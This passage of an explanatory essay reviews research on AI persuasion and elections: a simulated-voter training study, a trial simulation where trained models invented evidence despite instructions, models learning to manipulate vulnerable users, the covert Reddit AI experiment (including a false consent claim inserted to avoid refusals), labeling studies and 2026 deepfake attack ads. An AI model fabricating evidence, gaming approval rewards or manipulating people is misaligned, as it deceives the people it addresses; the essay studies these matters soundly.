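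The populism measure also counts milder language. "I will fight for the people" would qualify, though it attacks nobody, so the figures do not show how many statements attacked an opponent. El and Zou accept that populism can express genuine public feeling, but they treat it as a warning sign because it often oversimplifies problems and sets people against one another.

To measure disinformation, GPT-4o checks whether the numbers in a speech appear in the prompt, not whether the speech's claims are true. One biography in the paper credits a former prosecutor with overseeing most of the trials that sent a senator and 12 other defendants to prison. A speech that mentioned 13 defendants would be correct, but GPT-4o could flag it because 13 is not in the prompt. A false claim that a rival took bribes would not be flagged if it contained no number.

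### Why approval can favour hostile or false text

A slight preference among voters for hostile statements can make a model more hostile over repeated training, even if nobody asks for hostility. Models already write some hostile statements before anyone trains them to win votes. Suppose a quarter of a model's statements are hostile, and a hostile statement beats a non-hostile one 55% of the time. Then 26.9% of the winning statements will be hostile. If the model learns to reproduce that mix, and the researchers repeat the process, the share reaches 47% after ten rounds. El and Zou ran only one round, which may be one reason the changes they found were small.

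Invented numbers can spread in the same way. The simulated voters saw the two statements but not the biography, so they could not tell a real achievement from a made-up one. A precise figure could make a candidate sound effective, and the model was not penalized if the figure was wrong. The prompt still included the instruction to stay faithful to the biography, but the votes did not depend on whether the model obeyed it.

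Competition between the statements did not help, because neither was a reply to the other, whereas the debaters in the experiments by Khan and colleagues answered each other. The model wrote both statements about the same candidate, and nobody spoke for the "radical progressive left".

Voters need a reason to prefer one candidate, and votes are a stand-in for whether they got one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between a stand-in measure and the real goal tends to grow as developers optimise harder for the measure.

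### Film characters as voters

The simulated voters did not match the real electorate. Their personalities came from a collection of character profiles, and the paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiments with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They drew these details at random, so the second group did not match the real electorate either.

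Vote gains were larger with the second group, at 4.0 to 7.1 points. Populist language again rose for both models under both methods, by 19.3% on average. For Llama with text feedback, it rose from 20.87% to 24.38% of statements. But disinformation did not change on average, so the finding about populism is more reliable than the one about invented numbers. The models could evidently win votes without inventing more numbers.

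Both groups were still GPT-4o-mini, and a model's preferences may differ from a voter's. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models respond to real political messages that use persuasion techniques. The models' endorsement varied with technique and topic, which complicates using them as substitutes for people.

El and Zou tested the results on people only in the sales task. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions written before and after training, and preferred the later version in 56.2% of 925 choices. The figure in the simulation was almost the same, 55.9%. This match is some support for using simulated shoppers, but it may not extend to simulated voters, because real voters have party loyalties and may already know something about the candidates. El and Zou also suggest that real people might punish invented facts.

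The check on the AI judge, GPT-4o, was also small. Its labels matched human labels on 18 of 20 election statements for disinformation and 18 of 20 for populism.

### Stronger training and more invented evidence

No published study seems to have repeated the election experiment with larger models or real voters. The closest later work, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), replaces the election with a trial. It uses 1,221 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so an AI judge could check its claims against that list.

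The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward was almost entirely the rise in a juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Qwen3-8B raised a sceptical juror's belief by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In an 1804 murder case, where the evidence described a rumour that a ghost was haunting Hammersmith, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

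Wei and colleagues then compared 8,800 conversations to see which tactics went with larger changes in belief. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the most successful, but logical argument also did well. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training did not favor the honest ones. However, the juror was a model, and people may be harder to fool. In the third British experiment of 2025, inaccurate claims added almost nothing to a chatbot's persuasive effect on people.

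Some of the invented claims may have been errors rather than lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that their own inventions were false when the researchers asked about them. They made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately.

A campaign that wanted an honest model could try several remedies, but most of those that Wei and colleagues tested did little:

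- **Instructions.** Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. The model's written reasoning showed that it could identify the forbidden tactics, yet it still used them.
- **Detection.** Training the model to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them. It used about as many forbidden tactics as before.
- **Penalties.** Subtracting from the reward for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half. It worked better against pressure than against distortion.

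Penalties also limited the models' gains in persuasiveness. Training with them increased the change in the juror's belief by only about 27%, while training without them had increased it by three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for Qwen3-8B. The best results came from first showing the models clean examples by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then applying the penalty. Qwen3-8B then used 60.5% fewer forbidden tactics, and its effect on the juror grew by 48.5%.

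These models are small by the standards of 2026. Larger models may not behave better, since Wei and colleagues also cite a business simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used dishonest or coercive tactics when negotiating prices with suppliers.

### Training on the reactions of real people

Experiments with people give less reason to expect large gains in persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten disputed questions, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court. Different groups read texts from successive versions of a small Llama model. The researchers first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests to persuade. Training it on persuasive arguments then increased the change in people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with the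 version trained only on the websites.

They then trained the model to prefer arguments that had persuaded people more in an earlier study. This is close to training on winning statements, but it increased persuasion by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. The test may not have been very sensitive, since OpenAI's GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. The British researchers likewise found that training on successful conversations did not make models significantly more persuasive, though using a reward model to pick replies did.

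Companies can collect far more feedback than either team had. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta employees trained to write advertisements and tested on Facebook. A campaign with similar data could train on the reactions of voters, who differ in how easily they can be manipulated. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while treating the others properly. If a campaign's model did the same, and 2% of its conversations were with vulnerable voters, someone who read 50 conversations at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable voter.

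## Hidden AI authors on Reddit, and what labels change

In November 2024, a team of researchers began testing AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in most other studies, had not signed up for research. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and others try to change their minds. Posters award a "delta" to the writer of any reply that makes them reconsider. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and the team told neither the members nor the moderators about the experiment.

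### What the AI accounts posted

Over four months, the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts, according to its draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 1,783 comments, presumably because the accounts also answered people who wrote back.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, another model first used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on past comments that earned deltas. For each reply, the software generated 16 drafts, a model selected one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after at least ten minutes. A member of the team checked each comment for harmful content.

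In the prompt for the profiling model, the team falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team may have included this to stop the model from refusing.

Some accounts also invented a life story. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement and a patient who had received poor care abroad. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

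According to the draft, 18.0% of the personalised replies earned a delta, as did 16.8% of the generic ones and 9.0% of those from the specially trained model. The rate for human comments was 2.7%.

### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators asked the team to apologize and not to publish the results. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the team refused and that the two sides argued for more than a month. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April.

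Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers. The University of Zurich had already given the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice beforehand to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

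It is still unclear who was responsible for supervising the work. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The researchers eventually apologised, made the draft private and decided not to publish.

The researchers argued that telling users about the AI would have ruined the test, since someone running a real influence campaign would not announce it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. A test like that can compare arguments, but it can't show whether the person who posted an opinion would have changed their mind. That is a good reason to want field experiments, but it doesn't explain why this one needed an AI account posing as a rape survivor.

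### Why the success rates need care

The draft never went through peer review, and its comparison of AI with people is weak. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but did not randomize between AI and human replies. The human figure is the share of ordinary direct replies that led to a delta. It includes hasty objections, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. Some of the "human" comments may also have been written by AI, and nobody could check.

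In the draft, the personalised replies succeeded more often than those of about 98% of experienced members, who had each earned at least 30 deltas. Careless human comments are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap.

The team also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because the author or someone else later deleted them. People who delete a post may be less likely to have changed their minds. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the remaining 478 posts produced a delta. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced one, the AI's overall rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

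A delta, however, is a public acknowledgement that a reply changed some part of someone's view, not a measurement of their opinion, and nobody asked these people later what they believed. The 18% therefore can't be compared with the persuasive effects in the British experiments, which are average shifts on a scale.

Comparisons between types of AI reply are more reliable, because the researchers assigned the types at random. Personalised and generic replies differed by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, so searching people's posting histories brought no detectable benefit. Personal data also added little in the British experiments. The draft does not compare replies that contained an invented life story with replies that didn't, so readers cannot tell whether the lies helped.

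### Three things an author can hide

The Reddit accounts hid that a machine was writing, and some told false personal stories. Their aim of changing the reader's mind was clear, because the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it. By contrast, participants who talked with the chatbots with hidden goals in the DeepMind study knew they were talking with a machine, but not that it was trying to win them over.

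Hiding that a machine wrote a sound argument does not by itself make the argument manipulative. For example, one discussion in the draft is about paying teachers more if their subject is in demand, and the objection in one reply is that this would breed resentment between physics and English teachers. Anyone can weigh that objection by thinking about how schools work, and its merit doesn't depend on whether a model wrote it.

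Knowing whether an author is an AI matters more when readers have to take a claim on trust, or when they judge a view by how many people seem to hold it. Thirteen of the team's accounts were still active when the moderators listed them, and to other members they looked like thirteen people. Hiding an AI author can also be wrong for reasons other than manipulation, because members had chosen a place to argue with human beings. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asks whether members will still trust that they are arguing with people.

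Inventing a personal story is arguably the tactic that most clearly makes an argument manipulative, because the story serves as evidence. The account that claimed to work at a shelter wrote that it had "seen firsthand" how setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable. The claimed job makes this opinion look like testimony, which readers cannot check and may feel uncomfortable questioning. An invented identity can also make readers less suspicious. Someone who would look for prejudice in an attack on Black Lives Matter may stop looking when the writer claims to be Black.

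On Noggle's account, using the story is manipulation because the writer tried to give the reader a false reason for her belief. This holds even if the comment's other reasons support the conclusion without the story, in which case she may end up with a justified belief. On Klenk's account, the attempt also suggests that the writer would have used whatever worked.

A reader who doesn't know that someone is trying to persuade her lacks the protection of a barrister's audience, who know they are hearing one side. For a one-sided argument, hiding the aim to persuade is therefore more serious than hiding that an AI wrote it. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, hiding that aim is also close to what makes an argument manipulative.

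Hiding AI persuasion does not necessarily make it more effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

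The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concealment, because the hidden persuader had to wait for the topic to come up and the open one did not. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots cannot force users into a persuasive conversation. That is more reassuring about assistants people use for recipes and homework than about r/changemyview, where people ask for arguments against their views.

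### What an AI label changes

The simplest remedy for hidden AI authorship is to label the text as AI-written, but the label may not make the text less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. Everyone assigned to the same policy read the same message. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an expert AI model had generated it, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author.

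Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. There was no control group without a message, but this does not affect the comparison between labels. Messages labeled as AI-written raised support by 0.11 points more than unlabeled messages and 1.04 points less than messages labeled as human-written, and both differences could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about two points compared with no label. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it.

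However, the label in this experiment described the model as an expert trained in US policy, and a plain "AI-generated" label might work differently. The messages were also factual and dealt with policies on which few people have firm views. Labels do seem to matter in some settings. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

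An AI label can also make people more willing to listen. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read a message against their own position, so a supporter of vaccines read a case against vaccination. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some participants that people had written it and others that AI had. Participants who thought the message came from AI were more receptive to it in the first two experiments, more willing to share the opposing arguments and look for more information about them in the third, and less hostile towards the other side in the fourth.

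Tormala attributes this openness to people thinking that AI has no intention to persuade, is not inherently biased and has access to a lot of information. He points out that the research did not depend on whether the message was accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread. These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, because someone can give an argument a fairer hearing and still reject it.

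Not everyone sees AI as impartial. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants discussed their beliefs with a language model, and those who saw an AI label rated it about half a standard deviation less neutral than those who saw a human label. Zoizner et al. (2025) found that people judge news attributed to AI as negatively as news from politically opposed sources. The trust that Lu and her colleagues found may therefore depend on the subject or the setting.

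A truthful label can mislead people who do have that trust. Suppose the campaign against Councillor Reed prints version B of the speech, which leaves out the burst water main, and adds the line "This text was generated by AI". A reader who thinks AI takes no side may conclude that this is a neutral summary, even though the campaign ordered the text and chose its conclusion. If the campaign added the line to create that impression, the label is itself a palter. "Written by AI for the campaign against Councillor Reed" would correct the mistake, but she still wouldn't learn about the water main.

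Telling people about a chatbot's political leanings can make more difference than telling them it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots changed people's minds less when people thought the chatbots were politically biased. The stronger of two warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10. Such a warning protects people only if it is accurate. A campaign that falsely accused a rival's chatbot, or an impartial one, of bias would be poisoning the well.

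## AI-made attack advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections

Realistic video poses a harder problem than text because it looks like a record of something that happened. In the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided control of Congress for the rest of President Donald Trump's term, candidates and their allies ran advertisements that used AI to show opponents saying and doing things they never said or did. Many of these advertisements used deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of real people.

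### The Talarico advertisement, piece by piece

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign organisation, released an 85-second online advertisement against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale describes a lifelike AI-generated Talarico who speaks to the camera for more than a minute and appears to read out his own old posts, though the real Talarico never filmed the footage.

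The posts were real. Most dated from 2021 and dealt with transgender issues, race and religion. In one, Talarico called radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country. In another, from 2013, he recalled going as a teenager to an event held by Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Voters have good reason to care what a Senate candidate has written, so quoting him is fair.

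The NRSC also chose which posts to use, presumably looking for those most likely to put Texans off. A viewer could check that Talarico wrote them, but would find it harder to learn how typical they were or what he was responding to. Attack advertisements have always been selective, and most viewers know that a party won't quote its opponent's best lines.

Between the posts, the fake Talarico praises them with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching" and "oh, I love this one too". Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico had said anything of the kind. The invented praise suggests that Talarico still holds the views in the posts and is proud of them, although a post from 2021 is evidence only of what he thought in 2021.

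The NRSC also invented Talarico's manner. According to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the AI-generated Talarico beams in front of a Texas flag, and when a voice whispers "white men", he answers, "So true. So true." People reading a post have to guess the writer's tone, but here the NRSC chose the tone and conveyed it through Talarico's face and voice. A fact-checker going through the script would catch the invented remarks but could easily miss that the smile was invented too.

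### The "real words" defence

A source familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that these were "Talarico's real words" and that the committee had only visualised them, within legal and ethical limits. The source had no comment on the words that were not Talarico's. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, said Democrats were panicking at hearing Talarico's words.

The defence is reasonable for the posts themselves. Campaigns have long hired actors to read an opponent's words in a sinister voice, and the narrator of this advertisement calls it a "dramatic reading". But viewers know that an actor chose how to deliver the words, whereas when the candidate himself seems to be speaking, the delivery looks like evidence of how he feels. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgery at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that seeing the candidate read the posts "lands differently"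 and that people could reasonably call it deceptive.

The words "AI GENERATED" were on screen for almost the whole advertisement, in small, mostly faint type in a bottom corner. Farid did not notice them the first time he watched. Viewers who did notice them still could not tell from the label which parts the NRSC had made up. They might think the posts were fake too, or that Talarico had made the comments somewhere and AI had only re-enacted them. A label such as "Talarico wrote these posts, but we invented his comments and his delivery" would prevent both mistakes. Presumably, no campaign writes labels like that because they would spoil the performance.

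On Noggle's account, the invented pride makes the advertisement manipulative if the NRSC wanted viewers to believe in an attitude it had no evidence for. Showing only the text of the posts would be ordinary one-sided argument.

In September, Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee, posted a video that made it even harder to separate quotation from invention. In it, a fake Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis and draws in a Bible with crayons. A notice that some of the video was AI-generated appears after 20 seconds. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, writes that the video uses remarks Talarico did make but puts them in an unbelievable setting. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, calls the speech a fabricated monologue. If reporters describe the same video so differently, viewers are unlikely to know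 how much of it he really said.

### Invented lines and invented scenes

The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, made a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, in which he seems to say that he has just voted to keep the government shut down. The fake Ossoff adds that people say this would hurt farmers, but "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." The campaign could not defend the deepfake by saying that it used Ossoff's real words.

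Collins was free to argue that a vote had hurt farmers or that Ossoff knew little about farming, and Ossoff could have answered either charge. The campaign instead presented the charge as a confession by Ossoff, which made it look as though there was nothing left to dispute. A spokesperson defended the video as a new tactic for getting past lopsided media coverage. That is a reason for wanting attention, but it does not address whether the line was fair.

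NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) describes an AI-made advertisement against Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. The advertisement shows him laughing over a board game with two people in keffiyehs, the checkered Arab scarves. The game's cards read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A made-up family photograph shows him with four women in head-to-toe veils, and a voice says that destroying Israel and the West is "a mission" for "them".

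Front Line Action, a political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections) aligned with Senator Ted Cruz, sponsored the advertisement. It said the advertisement was "grounded" in El-Sayed's public statements, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). If El-Sayed had said something that showed sympathy for terrorists, the committee could have quoted it. The invented game let the committee suggest such sympathy without pointing to anything he had said or done.

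This advertisement carried a disclaimer that AI had created some or all of it. But a viewer who knew that nobody had ever played that game could still come away thinking that El-Sayed secretly hated his country. The disclaimer concerns the footage, so it doesn't address the damage done by what the footage implies about him and by inviting viewers to see his religion as proof. The advertisement would count as maligning on the DeepMind study's list of manipulative cues.

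| Advertisement | What was real | What its makers invented | What a viewer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRSC on Talarico | His old posts | His delivery and his comments on the posts | He recently read them out with pride |
| Collins on Ossoff | At most, a vote in the Senate | A confession in his own voice | He admitted that he knows nothing about farms |
| Front Line Action on El-Sayed | Public statements that the sponsor says it drew on | The game, the cards and the family photograph | He sympathises with terrorists |

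### Satire, and videos by Democrats

Many AI advertisements were too absurd to be mistaken for real events. Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's Republican opponent, released one in which El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians in Greek armour hide inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonpartisan advocacy group, calls satirical AI advertisements "the modern political cartoon" in The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*.

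The comparison to political cartoons works for the Trojan horse. Cartoonists have drawn politicians as snakes and puppets for centuries, and readers understand such drawings as opinion. The opinion may be unfair, as the hint of secret communism arguably is here, but drawing it with AI makes it little more unfair.

Other videos mixed jokes with assertions. During the Republican primary, Paxton's campaign showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing happily with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. In small print at the end, the campaign labeled the video as satire that did not represent real events. But the narrator said the two were opponents in public and "perfectly in step" in private, a claim about Cornyn's politics that could be true or false. Cornyn's campaign replied with an AI-made Paxton driving a convertible with "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", a reference to allegations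 of infidelity.

The Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, spliced AI clips into real footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger giving a speech. In one clip, she seems to say she is working hard to bring in "commie socialist Marxism". Anyone who follows politics can tell from the wording that this is a joke. If the line had been more plausible, the real footage around it would have made the fake much easier to believe.

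Democrats made AI videos too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted one of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, along with other content that was mostly obvious satire. The video mocked a president rather than an opponent on the ballot, and viewers were unlikely to think the arrests had happened. The image of Crockett in front of a massive crowd, from an advertisement for her unsuccessful Senate campaign, is more troubling. Her campaign would not say directly whether AI had generated it. The image attacked nobody, but people treat crowd size as evidence of support, so a fake crowd could mislead them more than a video of a president in handcuffs.

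### How many advertisements, and who paid for them

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan research group that tracks political advertising. It found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaign. Its May report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), put such spending in the 2026 campaign at $19.7 million or more, and the total kept rising until the vote.

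| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share of spending | Advertisements with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 88% | 27% |
| Eve of the vote | Nearly 300 | More than $187 million | More than 90% | A minority |

Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81% of the advertisements in the October count, and Democrats sponsored 12%. The last row comes from UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, which relays a report by the broadcaster CNBC. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives 90% as the Republican share of advertisements. This is probably an error, since other reports give 90% as the Republican share of spending,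 and the October share of advertisements was much lower.

Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI advertisements because their party's leaders support the technology. According to IBTimes UK, Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate with AI.

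For the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), researchers found AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in the advertisements they already tracked. They call the result an undercount, since well-made AI footage can go unnoticed. The share with a disclaimer is probably too high, because a disclaimer makes an AI advertisement easier to find. In September, the 69% of advertisements that lacked a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending.

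The totals include any advertisement made partly with AI, even if AI only supplied a stock shot of a handshake, so they don't measure deception. Rogers also released an AI video of himself fighting crime and rescuing a cat. The $187 million is less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups had spent on advertising by late October, according to Dale Leal. By then the attacks were common enough that *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) could list defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and the board game among their subjects.

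### Whether they changed votes

In the spring, strategists and experts told Reuters that the advertisements seemed effective, but after the vote, strategists were much less impressed. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) points out that many of the Republicans the advertisements supported lost. Paxton beat Cornyn in the primary and then lost to Talarico. In New York, Bruce Blakeman, who had used a fake video of Governor Kathy Hochul, also lost.

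These results are weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked. Paxton might have lost by more or by less without them. Republicans also faced a difficult year in many places, and candidates who are behind may be more willing to try something risky. "Didn't sway voters" is the strategists' judgement, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of any advertisement's effect on the vote.

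Experiments suggest a deepfake can damage a politician. In 2021, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed Dutch participants a deepfake of a Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion. Viewers thought less of him than a control group did. They thought no less of his party, except for a small group for whom the joke was especially offensive. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that deepfakes convinced many Americans of scandals that had never happened, though no more often than the same stories told in text or audio. On that evidence, the Ossoff video may have been no more believable than a false quotation in a leaflet, but it was probably far more likely to attract attention.

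Warning people that a video is fake often fails to stop it from influencing them. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still treated the person as guilty after being warned that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes at Purdue University, likewise told Reuters that disclaimers do not seem to stop false advertisements from persuading voters. Gallegos and colleagues also found that labels did not make AI-written policy messages less persuasive, but those messages were accurate. The deepfake result is much worse because people kept a false impression even though they knew it came from a fake video.

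Labeling an advertisement as AI-made can still hurt its sponsor. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, warns that AI attacks may backfire by lowering people's opinion of whoever made them. In a survey by the AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit, 95% of respondents said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. A campaign that expects this reaction has a reason to make its label faint or leave it out. Talarico's side saw the reaction as an opportunity and ended its own advertisements with the line "Made by humans, not A.I."

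Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the advertisements may have failed partly because they were often absurd. If he is right, the ones that were easiest to defend as satire were also the least persuasive, and we can learn little from the election about how well a realistic fake would work. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers will not be able to tell fakes from real footage.

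The advertisements may also have had purposes other than changing votes. Babwah Brennen's centre thinks they probably do more to raise money and mobilise supporters, and Paxton's Bible video included a code that viewers could scan to donate. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University worries less that people will believe the fakes than that they will dismiss real footage as fake, so that a politician caught on camera could deny it. About 61% of Americans, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, but this figure does not show whether they had.

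A fairly simple experiment could show what the NRSC's deepfake added. One group would read Talarico's posts as text, another would watch the deepfake read them without comment, and a third would watch the full advertisement, including the invented praise. If all three groups ended up with the same opinion of him, any damage would have come from the "real words". A lower opinion in the second group than in the first would be the effect of the invented delivery, and any further drop in the third would be the effect of the invented remarks.

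### State laws and the missing federal rule

No federal law regulates deepfakes in political advertising in general. The main exception covers only AI-generated voices in robocalls. In 2024 a consultant working for the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips arranged a robocall that used an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned such voices in robocalls days later. Bills against deceptive videos of federal candidates have not got past the relevant committees in Congress, and critics argue that such rules would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

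By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide for campaigns. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and some also ban certain deepfakes. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame this patchwork of laws for the number of advertisements that don't disclose their use of AI. Even a clear duty to disclose leaves room for dispute about what it covers. In Oregon, election officials had to consider whether one campaign's AI video needed a disclaimer, OPB (2026) reports.

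Texas has one of the strictest laws. Since 2019, making and publishing a deepfake video intended to deceive and to hurt a candidate has been a crime there, punishable by up to a year in jail. But the law applies only in the 30 days before an election, and the NRSC released its advertisement in March, long before the November vote. If the NRSC had released it in October, it could still have pointed to the label as evidence that it did not intend to deceive anyone.

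Courts have tested few of these laws. The best-known case began when Christopher Kohls used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of her campaign advertisements. California then banned materially deceptive election content and required large labels on parody, and Kohls sued. In 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law, noting that a label of the required size would have filled Kohls's screen. In 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. Lawmakers still have to find a label size that doesn't obscure the speech but is easier to notice than the label in the Talarico advertisement, which was so small that an expert missed it.

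YouTube requires campaigns to disclose when their advertisements show altered or synthetic people or events. Meta has a tool that gives information about advertisements the company believes were made with help from third-party AI. X leaves it to advertisers to obey the law.

A race in Wisconsin shows how a campaign can get round rules about likeness. The state's law restricting political deepfakes has a gap for federal candidates, according to Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, posted a video in which a fake version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, plans to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". In a letter, she demanded that he stop and accused him of violating the spirit of the state's law. He kept making AI videos but used her image less often, and began to portray her as an animated duck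 with a voice very like hers.

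## Where developers and EU law draw the line

American laws on AI in political advertising mostly cover realistic fakes of candidates and usually don't apply to written speeches or a chatbot's arguments. The most important rules for text are those developers set for their own models and, in the European Union, the AI Act of 2024.

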